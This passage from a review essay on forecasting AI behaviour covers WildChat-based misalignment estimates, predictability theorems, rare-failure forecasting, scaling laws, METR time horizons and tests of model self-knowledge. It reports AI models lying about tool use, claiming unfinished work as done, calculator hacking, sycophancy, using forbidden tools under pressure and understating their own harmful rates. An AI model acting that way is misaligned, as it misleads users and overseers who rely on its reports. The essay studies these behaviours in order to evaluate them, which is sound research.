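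*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor could use such estimates to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to notice that a problem's rate had doubled since the last release.

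The predictions were much worse for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished incomplete work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these categories as for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such short conversations give a model few chances to misreport a long task. Even so, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a similar rate in WildChat and in real use.

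Auditors also cannot usually read a model's chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for the categories of misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll tested more models and found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't easily tell whether the model had doubts.

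Unlike private conversations, public ones let anyone compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply was misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented, high-stakes conversations. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

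Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with a different judge and the order hardly changed, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. They also offer two explanations for the agreement with Petri. The WildChat ranking may reflect a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high, or both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inaccuracy and excessive compliance. In the second case, neither ranking would be much evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

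No one has compared WildChat forecasts with rates in real use for other companies' models. An auditor who applied the method to one of these models would have to assume that the errors are about as large as they are for OpenAI's. The company could test that assumption without releasing any conversations by publishing its observed rates for a few of the same categories.

### What the results show about theory

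Williams and colleagues do not discuss whether forecasting needs a theory, but their best result, the forecast for lying about tools, supports the view that tested predictions are enough, because they predicted the increase without having to explain it.

But the same procedure produced the forecast for calculator hacking, and before release nothing indicated that this forecast was the less reliable of the two. With enough releases, OpenAI might learn from the record alone which categories to distrust. If OpenAI had known why GPT-5.4 uses its browser as a calculator, it might have seen the problem sooner, for instance by learning that the behaviour depends on a feature missing from the simulation, but no one has shown that such an explanation was available.

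The failure of the primary hypothesis is not evidence for theory either, because the "no change" forecast also uses no theory. To show that a theory helps, someone would have to derive forecasts from it that are more accurate than both the simulation and the old rates on the same release.

The study provides even less evidence about unfamiliar conditions, because all four models belong to one series and their users did broadly similar things with them. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

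For those who judge a predictor only by its fitness for a use, the relevant use is the one OpenAI described at launch, which was mainly to check for worrying increases in misbehaviour. OpenAI took the forecasts as a further sign that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" of this kind. Five of the 20 behaviours then more than doubled: lying about tools, calculator hacking, hateful content, extremism and the encouragement of emotional dependence. All remained rare in absolute terms, and the figure for extremism in GPT-5.2 came from only a couple of cases.

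Even the revised forecasts predicted a doubling from GPT-5.2's observed rate for only one of the five, lying about tools. There were no false alarms. A company would therefore have good reason to investigate a predicted doubling before release, but little reason to be reassured if none was predicted.

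## Whether behaviour can be predicted in conditions that were never tested

OpenAI's forecasts for the GPT-5 series concerned new models used in familiar ways. The case for a theory is stronger when the use is also unfamiliar, for instance when a company gives a system a new tool or offers it to a new group of customers. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), from Google DeepMind, calculates how much past behaviour can reveal about a system's choices in such conditions. Other researchers make predictions by assuming that patterns in their data will continue for more users, larger models or later years.

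### An agent with an internal model

The agent in this analysis makes decisions using an internal model of causes and effects. The model lists variables, such as a patient's treatment, blood pressure and recovery, and has a rule for working out each one from the others and from hidden factors. To predict the effect of an intervention, the agent replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and recalculates the rest. It then picks the decision with the best average outcome. Like Friedman's billiard player, a real AI system only has to behave as if it had such a model, and Bellot and colleagues don't claim that it has one.

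An agent is called grounded in an environment if its internal model gives the correct probabilities for the consequences of every decision there. A medical AI might become grounded in one hospital by treating many patients and learning from the results. Someone who has watched it long enough knows the same probabilities but can't see the rules in its internal model. Several sets of rules may produce those probabilities but lead to different predictions about what would happen if something in the hospital changed.

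The observer can still look for a decision that would be inferior under every set of rules that fits the observations. If there is one, the agent is weakly predictable, because the observer can rule out that decision. If the observer can rule out every decision but one, the agent is strongly predictable. Weak predictability is enough for some safety purposes, since the decision ruled out may be the dangerous one.

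Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for an intervention that fixes some variables, Z, at the values z. Let c be what the agent knows about the case when it decides, and let the outcome Y lie between 0 and 1. The observer can rule out decision r if and only if, for some other decision d,

low(d) − high(r) > 0,

where

low(d) = E_d[Y | c, z] P_d(c, z) / (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z))

high(r) = (E_r[Y | c, z] P_r(c, z) + 1 − P_r(z)) / (P_r(c, z) + 1 − P_r(z)).

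P_d and E_d are the probabilities and averages in the familiar environment when the agent takes decision d. low(d) is the worst average outcome that d could have after the intervention, and high(r) is the best that r could have. If low(d) is greater than high(r), no agent of this kind would choose r.

When the agent knows nothing else about the case, both denominators equal 1, and 1 − P_r(z) is the share of cases in which Z had some other value. Nobody has seen how those cases would have turned out at z, so high(r) counts them all as successes, while low(d) counts the corresponding cases for d as failures. The inequality is easier to satisfy if z was common in the familiar environment, d did well there and r did badly. If z occurred in half the cases or fewer whatever the agent did, the observer cannot rule anything out, however well d did.

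### Two models that fit the same patients

In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and hidden factors divide the patients into five equally common types. A clinic wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows which patients recover with treatment 0 and with treatment 1, in that order, according to two possible internal models.

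| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcome, both models | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| 2 | 0 | No, yes | No, no | Yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | Yes, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | No, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| Recovery rate | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit every observation from the familiar hospital, and an AI using either one prefers treatment 1 there. With the drug, an AI using model A still prefers treatment 1, but one using model B switches to treatment 0. The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, but different ones for the other three types, because nobody has seen how those patients respond at that pressure.

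The observer can work out the limits of this disagreement without listing any models. With treatment 1, types 1 and 4 recover at a pressure of 1, which makes 0.4 of all patients. The other 0.6 might all recover or all fail to, so the recovery rate with the drug lies between 0.4 and 1. With treatment 0, only type 4 recovers at that pressure, so the rate lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Hence

lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

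lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 = 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8.

The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if treatment 1 has an advantage above zero even in the worst case, and can rule out treatment 1 only if treatment 0 does. Both worst-case advantages are negative, so the AI might choose either treatment. The observations still narrow the possibilities, because without them both advantages would be −1 in the worst case.

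Watching more patients in the same hospital would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. This is an exact case of the underdetermination that Oreskes and colleagues described. A different mix of patients could make the AI's choice predictable. If 90% had a blood pressure of 1, with the same recovery rates at that pressure, treatment 1 would cure at least 90% of all patients who took the drug. Treatment 0 would cure at most 55%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

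### Looser assumptions

Real systems will meet these assumptions only roughly, so Bellot and colleagues loosen several of them. The table gives the lowest possible advantage of each treatment in the medical example.

| Assumption | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and the drug fixes blood pressure at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
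| The AI pursues its own idea of health, which covers at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| A blood pressure of 1 becomes common (90% of patients) for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure changes in some unspecified way | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, the observations do not help predict the agent's decision. Theorem 3 extends this result to every agent in the analysis. If all that is known is that some variable will behave differently, no record of past behaviour can rule out any decision. An agent that notices only large differences between its options is also harder to predict, because d must then exceed r by some margin.

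The range narrows if the observer knows, for example, that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once a certain measured trait is taken into account. It also narrows if the AI is grounded in several environments. If the AI had already treated patients who take the drug, and the observer had seen the results, nothing would remain unknown.

The theorem applies only in part to systems that do not maximise anything. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that some systems may lack the consistency and rationality it requires. For example, an AI might have learned never to give a treatment that it classes as harmful, whatever the average benefit, or it might choose differently when a doctor rewords the question, as the models in Jo and Wilson's tests did. The theorem's guarantee that an agent won't take a particular decision does not cover such systems. Its negative result still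 applies if an observer doesn't know whether a system maximises anything, because the observer then has to consider other kinds of system as well as every maximiser that fits the data, which cannot shorten the list of possible decisions. The list gets shorter only if the observer knows what rule the system follows instead of maximising.

This is a strong argument against relying on a track record alone in new conditions, but it doesn't show that a forecaster needs an account of how the system works. A trial with the drug would settle the medical example, and better knowledge of the patients might too. The bounds also cover every model that fits the data, however far-fetched, which Bellot and colleagues mention as a possible limitation. A forecaster with good reason to think model A much more likely than model B could sensibly bet on treatment 1, but that reason would have to come from outside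 the hospital's records.

### Rare failures among familiar requests

A launch can create untested conditions just by multiplying the number of users. The 3/n bound described earlier is of limited help here because it treats every clean test alike, however close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, account for near misses by estimating each test query's elicitation probability, the share of replies that would show the unwanted behaviour if the model answered the query repeatedly. A query that has produced only refusals may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

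Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of queries that score higher) = a × score + b.
3. Extend the line to the share that matters at launch, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about one in 460 for 10,000 queries and about one in 60 for 100,000.

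The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually high values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, such values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. So the method relies on a theory, but one about samples in general rather than language models.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from small sets of these queries and checked them against much larger sets. As a baseline, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

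| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance that at least one reply gives the instructions (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel method was clearly better than the baseline, underestimating the highest probability in 34% of cases rather than 72%. Its forecasts of that probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, or 86% of the time when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. But with 72% of forecasts within a factor of ten and an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must be wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these errors may be harmless, because the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute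 error was below 0.02.

Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full replies to each query. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether any query would elicit the behaviour more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in open-ended work.

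In this study, the test and "deployment" queries differed only in number. They came from the same source, and the larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries but have not tested this. They also point out that real attackers adapt to a model and that people use new models in new settings.

Even without any change in the users, a small test can miss a whole category of requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a paper on making agents' worst failures easier to forecast, gives the probability of this. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a rare category that makes up a share ε of all requests. The chance that none of the m test requests belongs to it, but at least one of the N requests after launch does, is

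(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ].

If the category makes up one request in 100,000, a developer who tests 1,000 requests before a launch that will receive a million has about a 99% chance of seeing no such requests in testing but at least one in use. In that case, the ten highest test scores would all come from ordinary requests, and even if they fell exactly on a straight line, a forecast from that line could be far too low.

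Later work has mostly improved the measurement of individual probabilities. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) let a model begin many replies and repeatedly shift computation towards the beginnings that look most likely to end in the rare failure. This took fewer samples than waiting for failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using such precise estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Better inputs would reduce the noise in the ten highest scores, but they can't reveal a category that is missing from the test.

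*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses extreme value theory to forecast the risk of unseen queries. Its 7,725 queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. It used 30% of them for testing and the other 70% to stand in for deployment. The deployment set was therefore little more than twice the size of the test set, so the extrapolation was much easier than the one a real launch requires.

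### Larger models

Developers also want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. As developers add computing power and data, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. A downstream scaling law uses the loss of smaller models to predict how well a larger one will perform on a task, such as answering science questions.

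This second step is much less dependable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. A task that departs from a straight line might still follow another curve, and Lourie and colleagues want researchers to model those cases too. But a developer would have to know which curve applies before training the larger model.

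*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) says that as models grow, some abilities appear suddenly, some get worse, and some get worse before they get better. According to the paper, well-chosen scores remove some of this irregularity but not all of it. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its success rate on each step rises steadily from 60% to 80% and then to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.6% to 11% and then to 60%. Scoring only finished tasks would make the steady progress on each step look like a sudden leap.

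Researchers have had more success finding out when loss is a good guide. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss corresponded to capability as long as the training data stayed the same. The relationship held when they changed the model's size, its design, or how it divides text into pieces. This supports the view that tested predictions are enough, because the researchers found the condition by experiment and not from a theory of language models. But a company that changes its training data for the next model would have to show that the old relationship still holds, or fit a new one.

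### The years behind a trend

Forecasts of future AI systems often ignore the details of training and extrapolate a trend over time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known example. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take to complete tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes (5.3 hours). It gives three doubling times for the best models' horizons, each based on data starting in a different year. The last two columns of the table extend each trend from Claude Opus 4.5.

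| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

All three forecasts assume exponential growth, but after two years they range from less than two working weeks to about 40. A forecaster who reports only one of them has made the most important choice before fitting a model.

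The measured growth also depends on which tasks are in the test. METR had just enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks. On the old test, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about tenfold growth in a year instead of 17-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

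Errors in the human times seem to affect the speed of the trend less than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for these errors in several ways, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, one plausible kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time.

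A deeper question is whether equal steps on METR's scale represent equal progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. A test can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, so claims that progress is speeding up have no firm meaning. METR's unit, human time, is easier to interpret than a test score, but the objection still applies. The statistician Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

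Fithian's result might explain part of the rapid growth since 2024. GPT-4o, released that year, had a horizon of about six minutes, so its successors could gain several doublings in the easy range. But the result probably doesn't explain all of the growth, because the horizon also rose quickly above that range. It went from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling about every 113 days. That estimate rests on two models, whose horizons are uncertain.

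The trend may also not hold for other kinds of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Exponential growth continued for some capabilities, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that time horizons on real research tasks inside OpenAI are much shorter than extrapolating METR's trends would suggest, and that they grew much more slowly between June and October.

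### Choosing a window without a theory

A supporter of track records could choose between the windows by testing them on past data. At several earlier dates, a forecaster would fit one trend to all the data then available and another to the latest two years, then check which better predicted the next year's models. This requires no theory, but METR doesn't have enough history to do it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post on the January figures, notes that the first signs of faster growth rested on six data points. And if the trend changes only once, there is no earlier change to test a detection rule on. A forecaster who tries several windows and keeps the one with the most striking result also repeats the jelly-bean mistake, so the forecaster should choose the rule in advance.

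Sometimes the choice of trend doesn't matter. If a company wants safeguards ready before models can complete two days of human work (16 hours), it has less than a year from Claude Opus 4.5 on all three trends. If the threshold is two working weeks, the trend since 2024 also reaches it within a year, but the trend since 2019 takes more than two years. A company could prepare for the fastest trend without deciding which trend is right, but this may be expensive.

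Otherwise, the forecaster needs a reason to expect recent conditions to last, and the available reasons are rough theories of the trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful actions. Companies had been rapidly increasing its share of their computing budgets. Because that share can't keep growing at the same rate, the post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Another theory, that AI systems could speed up progress further by helping with AI research, leads to the opposite forecast.

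METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence for further acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. But it warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration comes from the choice of comparison period.

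The choice of models has a similar effect. The commentator Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that material had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but it had no confidence in that conclusion. Anyone who extends the fastest trend has to assume the conclusion is right.

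## Whether measured traits and self-descriptions predict behaviour

Besides extending a trend, an evaluator can predict behaviour in untested conditions by measuring a trait, such as reasoning ability or honesty, or by asking the system to describe itself. Asking is easier, but it works only if the system can describe itself accurately. Either approach is worthwhile only if it predicts behaviour better than a simple baseline.

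### Placing tasks and systems on one scale

If all questions separate strong systems from weak ones equally sharply, the earlier formula for item response theory simplifies to

probability of a correct answer = σ(θ − b).

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability θ and difficulty b, so the two share one scale, and a system has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Suppose chatbot A gets a question right in 50% of attempts and chatbot B gets it right in 73%. B's ability is then one unit higher than A's. If A gets a second question right in 27% of attempts, that question is one unit harder than the first. The theory therefore predicts that B will get the second question right half the time, even though nobody has tested B on it.

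Analysts take a table of right and wrong answers from many systems and find the abilities and difficulties that make those answers most probable. Adding one unit to every ability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions, so analysts have to fix the zero point by convention, for instance at the average ability of the systems tested. A system's score can then fall just because stronger systems have joined the table. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, consider this a serious weakness for evaluating AI, where the systems being compared change quickly. A bigger problem for forecasters is that a question's difficulty is estimated from results on that same question, so they can't use this method to forecast success on a new question unless they have some way to judge its difficulty in advance.

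### Rating questions by what they demand

Zhou and colleagues judge a question's difficulty with 18 rubrics, each rating one demand from 0 (absent) to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Time is rated separately from ability, since ten easy sums take longer than one but require no more quantitative reasoning. In a classic psychology puzzle, the test-taker must say where Sally will look for her marble, which Anne has moved without her knowing. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A 19th number records how hard the answer is to guess, so a question with four options gets 75%, the chance that a random guess is wrong.

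The researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these questions, agreement between its ratings and the consensus of five human raters averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 generally counts as good.

A system's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, calculated only from questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many level-5 questions to the test would lower that percentage to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding new systems to the comparison wouldn't change its ability either, because the calculation uses only Llama's own answers.

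These profiles can help explain puzzling scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the version published in *Nature*, describe a small DeepSeek model that scored 61.8% on competition mathematics problems and 59.1% on GPQA, a science benchmark. The creators of each benchmark say it tests reasoning. GPQA demands less reasoning than the mathematics problems but much more scientific knowledge, which could explain why the model did no better on it.

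### Forecasts for unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, a collection of decision trees, for each of 15 language models. Each forest takes the 19 numbers for a question and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared this method with a forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a language model that they trained to predict success from the full text.

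The table shows the preprint's results, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A predictor that forecast the model's average accuracy for every question would score 0.5.

| Test questions | Demand ratings | Summary of words | Trained language model |
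|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

For familiar tasks, the demand ratings ranked questions no better than the trained language model did, though they took far fewer resources to use. They did better by comparison as the questions became less familiar. The probabilities based on them were also more accurate. On unfamiliar benchmarks, these were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 and 12 for the other two methods.

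This is some of the best evidence so far that theory helps in new conditions, as Cox argued it would. The rubrics, which come from psychologists' and AI researchers' ideas about what makes tasks hard, transferred better than patterns learned from the text alone. But the theory is a rough one about tasks. It doesn't explain how a language model works, and nobody had to settle it before using it.

The study gives less direct support for treating "reasoning ability" as a property of systems. The random forests are trained on the demands of each question and the model's record of right and wrong answers, not on the ability scores. Zhou and colleagues say that one can also forecast by comparing abilities with demands, but they recommend a trained predictor instead. They also found that six of the dimensions predict about as well as all 19, so the claim that the 18 scales measure separate abilities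 would need other evidence.

The forecasts were less reliable for the models most like today's. When whole benchmarks were new, the forecasts scored 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, down from 0.81 when only the tasks were new. For GPT-4o, the score fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker forecasts to a shortage of very hard questions, and propose a further rubric for questions rated 5 or above. Current systems are much stronger than o1, so this extension is now needed. The questions were also all text with answers that a program could grade, which makes them very different from tasks that take an AI system several hours.

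Other researchers have reused the ratings. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of benchmarks, which saves computing power. This use doesn't test whether the ratings predict success on unfamiliar tasks.

### Questionnaires written for people

Developers also want to know what a system tends to do, as well as what it can do. Psychologists often measure people's tendencies with questionnaires, and some researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models. *AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Pellert and colleagues with tests of personality, values and moral norms. It also reports that Pellert's team and others doubted whether such tests are valid for language models, because small changes to a prompt can change the answers.

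Li and colleagues tried to address these doubts with a 13-statement questionnaire about online shopping. The statements cover whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent will keep buying from Amazon. The questionnaire is based on the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory that people who find a technology useful and easy to use are more likely to intend to use it. The researchers gave the questionnaire to two OpenAI models and two Meta Llama models. They report that the answers generally met the usual standards for convergent, discriminant, predictive and external validity, and that the newer models did better.

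Here, "predictive validity" means that some answers predict other answers. A language model that agrees with "I will purchase products from Amazon next time I need them" won't buy anything, so there is no behaviour to check. A match with human data doesn't help much either, because a model trained on human writing could learn which opinions go together without holding any of them.

The method may also have made the answers more consistent with each other. Models gave almost the same answers every time, so the researchers started each questionnaire with a random answer to a random question, then showed the model all the previous answers before asking for the next one. A model that was only producing a plausible continuation of the questionnaire would give related answers.

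These problems show why human psychological theory is hard to apply to AI systems. Psychologists can validate a questionnaire by checking, across thousands of people, whether those with different scores behave differently. Varied answers from one language model aren't a sample of different individuals in this sense. Some human traits may not apply to models at all. Zhou and colleagues, for example, left working memory and processing speed out of their scales because they thought these traits were largely uninformative about AI systems.

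A better test would compare a model's answers with its actions. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) cite five studies in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings, and four that found persistent gaps between the two. They object that both groups of studies lack a baseline prediction made without asking the model. If every chatbot says it values honesty and rarely lies, each one's answer matches its behaviour, but we could have predicted that behaviour equally well without asking it.

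### A test of self-knowledge

Blandfort and Pawar included such baselines in their study. They tested 12 configurations of language models. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the others were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with its reasoning mode on and off. They used nine evaluations, each divided into conditions, and measured how often each model showed the behaviour being tested in each condition. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user insists on a wrong one.

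A predictor estimates the rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the estimated and measured rates. Estimates that are all too low can therefore still score well, but a predictor that gives the same estimate for every condition scores zero.

Measured rates contain random error, so even a perfect predictor would usually score below 1. Suppose a model's true rates average 30% and vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Measuring each rate on 20 questions adds a random error of about the same size. Half of the variation in the measured rates is then noise, and even predicting every true rate exactly would give a correlation of only about 0.7. Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the noise ceiling and estimate it by simulating repeated measurements. They excluded combinations of model and evaluation if the ceiling was below 0.71 or the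 model never showed the behaviour, which left 93 of the 108. Without these exclusions, a low score could mean that there was nothing stable to predict.

They chose the settings for each method on one part of the data and wrote down their main claims before scoring the rest. The table gives the average correlations on the held-out part for all 15 methods.

| Information used | How the prediction is made | Correlation |
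|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model predicts its own rate | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model predicts the rate for AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Description of the situation | The model says how often it would put one value before another | 0.09 |
| Description of the situation | The model picks the situation in which it is more likely to act | 0.22 |
| Description of the situation | Average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.10 |
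| Measured rates in other conditions | The model predicts its own rate | 0.19 |
| Measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4 predicts from the same examples | 0.28 |
| Measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4 predicts from a written summary of the record | 0.30 |
| Exact test items | The model predicts its own rate | 0.24 |
| Exact test items | The model predicts the rate for AI agents in general | 0.28 |
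| Exact test items | Average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
| Exact test items | The model compares items from two conditions | 0.22 |
| Substitute scenarios | An AI model writes them from the description, and the model's behaviour is measured | 0.14 |
| Substitute scenarios | The same, but the writer also sees exact test items | 0.11 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Average of their rates | 0.53 |

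The question about values most resembles a values questionnaire, and its correlation of 0.09 gives little reason to rely on such questionnaires. Asking a model directly how often it would do something was almost useless. Showing it the exact items helped, but the improvement may not reflect self-knowledge.

### What the controls rule out

A model could predict its own behaviour moderately well just from knowing how AI systems usually behave. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar gave models the same items but asked about "capable AI agents in general". If models had special knowledge of themselves, their answers about themselves should have predicted their behaviour better than these general answers. The answers about themselves did slightly worse, and the uncertainty is consistent with an advantage of at most about 0.03.

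Other models' answers about themselves, averaged together, also predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). Averaging gave the other models' answers a slight advantage by removing some of the noise, so the researchers also compared each model's answers separately with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models, so almost nothing in them was specific to the model that gave them.

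If a model has inner knowledge to add to its past record, that record should be more useful to it than to other models. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of the same record than the model itself did, but it may simply be a better forecaster. In a further check on the earlier part of the data, six models each read all six models' records. They predicted their own behaviour no better than the others', with a correlation of 0.24 for their own and 0.25 for the others'.

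Models clearly gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On the six evaluations of harmful behaviour, a model's estimate of its own rate was on average 15 percentage points lower than its estimate for AI agents in general. On a test of whether models use forbidden tools under pressure, every model predicted a rate of zero in every condition, but the true rates averaged 42%. The researchers added the comparison with AI agents in general after seeing the results, but they had predicted in advance that models would understate their own rates.

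The wording "would you" may be partly responsible, because it invites a statement of policy ("I would not") instead of an estimate of frequency. In one check, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about AI assistants in general. Techniques that let models answer without openly admitting to a behaviour didn't reveal hidden self-knowledge. For one of these, the researchers asked some models how many behaviours on a list they would show, but not which ones, and the answers did not correlate overall with behaviour.

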